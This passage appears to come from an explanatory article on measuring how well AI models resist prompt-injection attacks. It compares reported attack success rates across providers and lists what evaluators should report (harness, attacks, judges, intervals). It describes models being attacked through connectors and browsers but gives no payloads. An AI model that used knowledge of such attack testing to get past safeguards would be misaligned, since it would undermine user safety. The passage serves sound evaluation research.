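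The difference between providers is therefore better established than the order of Sol and Terra, but its cause is harder to identify because Anthropic and OpenAI train their models differently and the table has no capability scores. The table supports the claim that Opus 5 resisted these attacks much better than the GPT-5.6 models, as available to customers, but it can't show that greater capability was the reason.

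### What to report

Results from different companies are often impossible to compare because each reports something different. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's browser attack success rate of 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 can't be compared directly. OpenAI tested known attacks on connectors, which link a model to other services, while Anthropic used an adaptive attacker in a browser. OpenAI's later system card lists GPT-5.5's connector score as 1.000. OpenAI says it takes these comparison scores from the latest versions of its older models, so the same model name can have different scores at different times.

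The following table lists what a reader needs to interpret a comparison or repeat it.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Tester | Who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether they sell any of the models |
| Model version | Exact version and test dates |
| Host | Who ran the model, how the evaluator reached it, and which filters were on |
| Harness | Name and fixed version, tools, and answers to permission requests |
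| Settings | System prompt, reasoning effort, temperature and context window |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps, time and money, and the share of runs that reached them |
| Attacks | Number, source models, selection rule, tries per goal, and whether the attacker adapted |
| Judge | Who or what decided success, which version, and how often it was wrong |
| Counts | Attempts and successes for each model, refusals, and benign utility |
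| Intervals | Intervals for rates and for the main differences, and whether they allow for related attacks and models |
| Exclusions | Every model, run or attack left out, the reason, and the results with it included |

The exact version matters even for a new model. After OpenAI published *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to an August version for paying ChatGPT users and a July version for Codex users.

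The wording of a conclusion should match what the analysis can support. A descriptive claim is about the models and attacks in the test:

*In Anthropic's July 2026 test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.*

A predictive claim is about models outside the test, so it should include the uncertainty. For the Arena, a suitable sentence would be:

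*Across 13 models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond scores and ASR was −0.31 (95% interval −0.74 to 0.29), which is too uncertain to predict how secure another model will be.*

A causal claim has to state its main assumption. For the six invented models, it could read:

*If each provider gave all its models the same security training, ten more points of capability reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 21% in these two families.*
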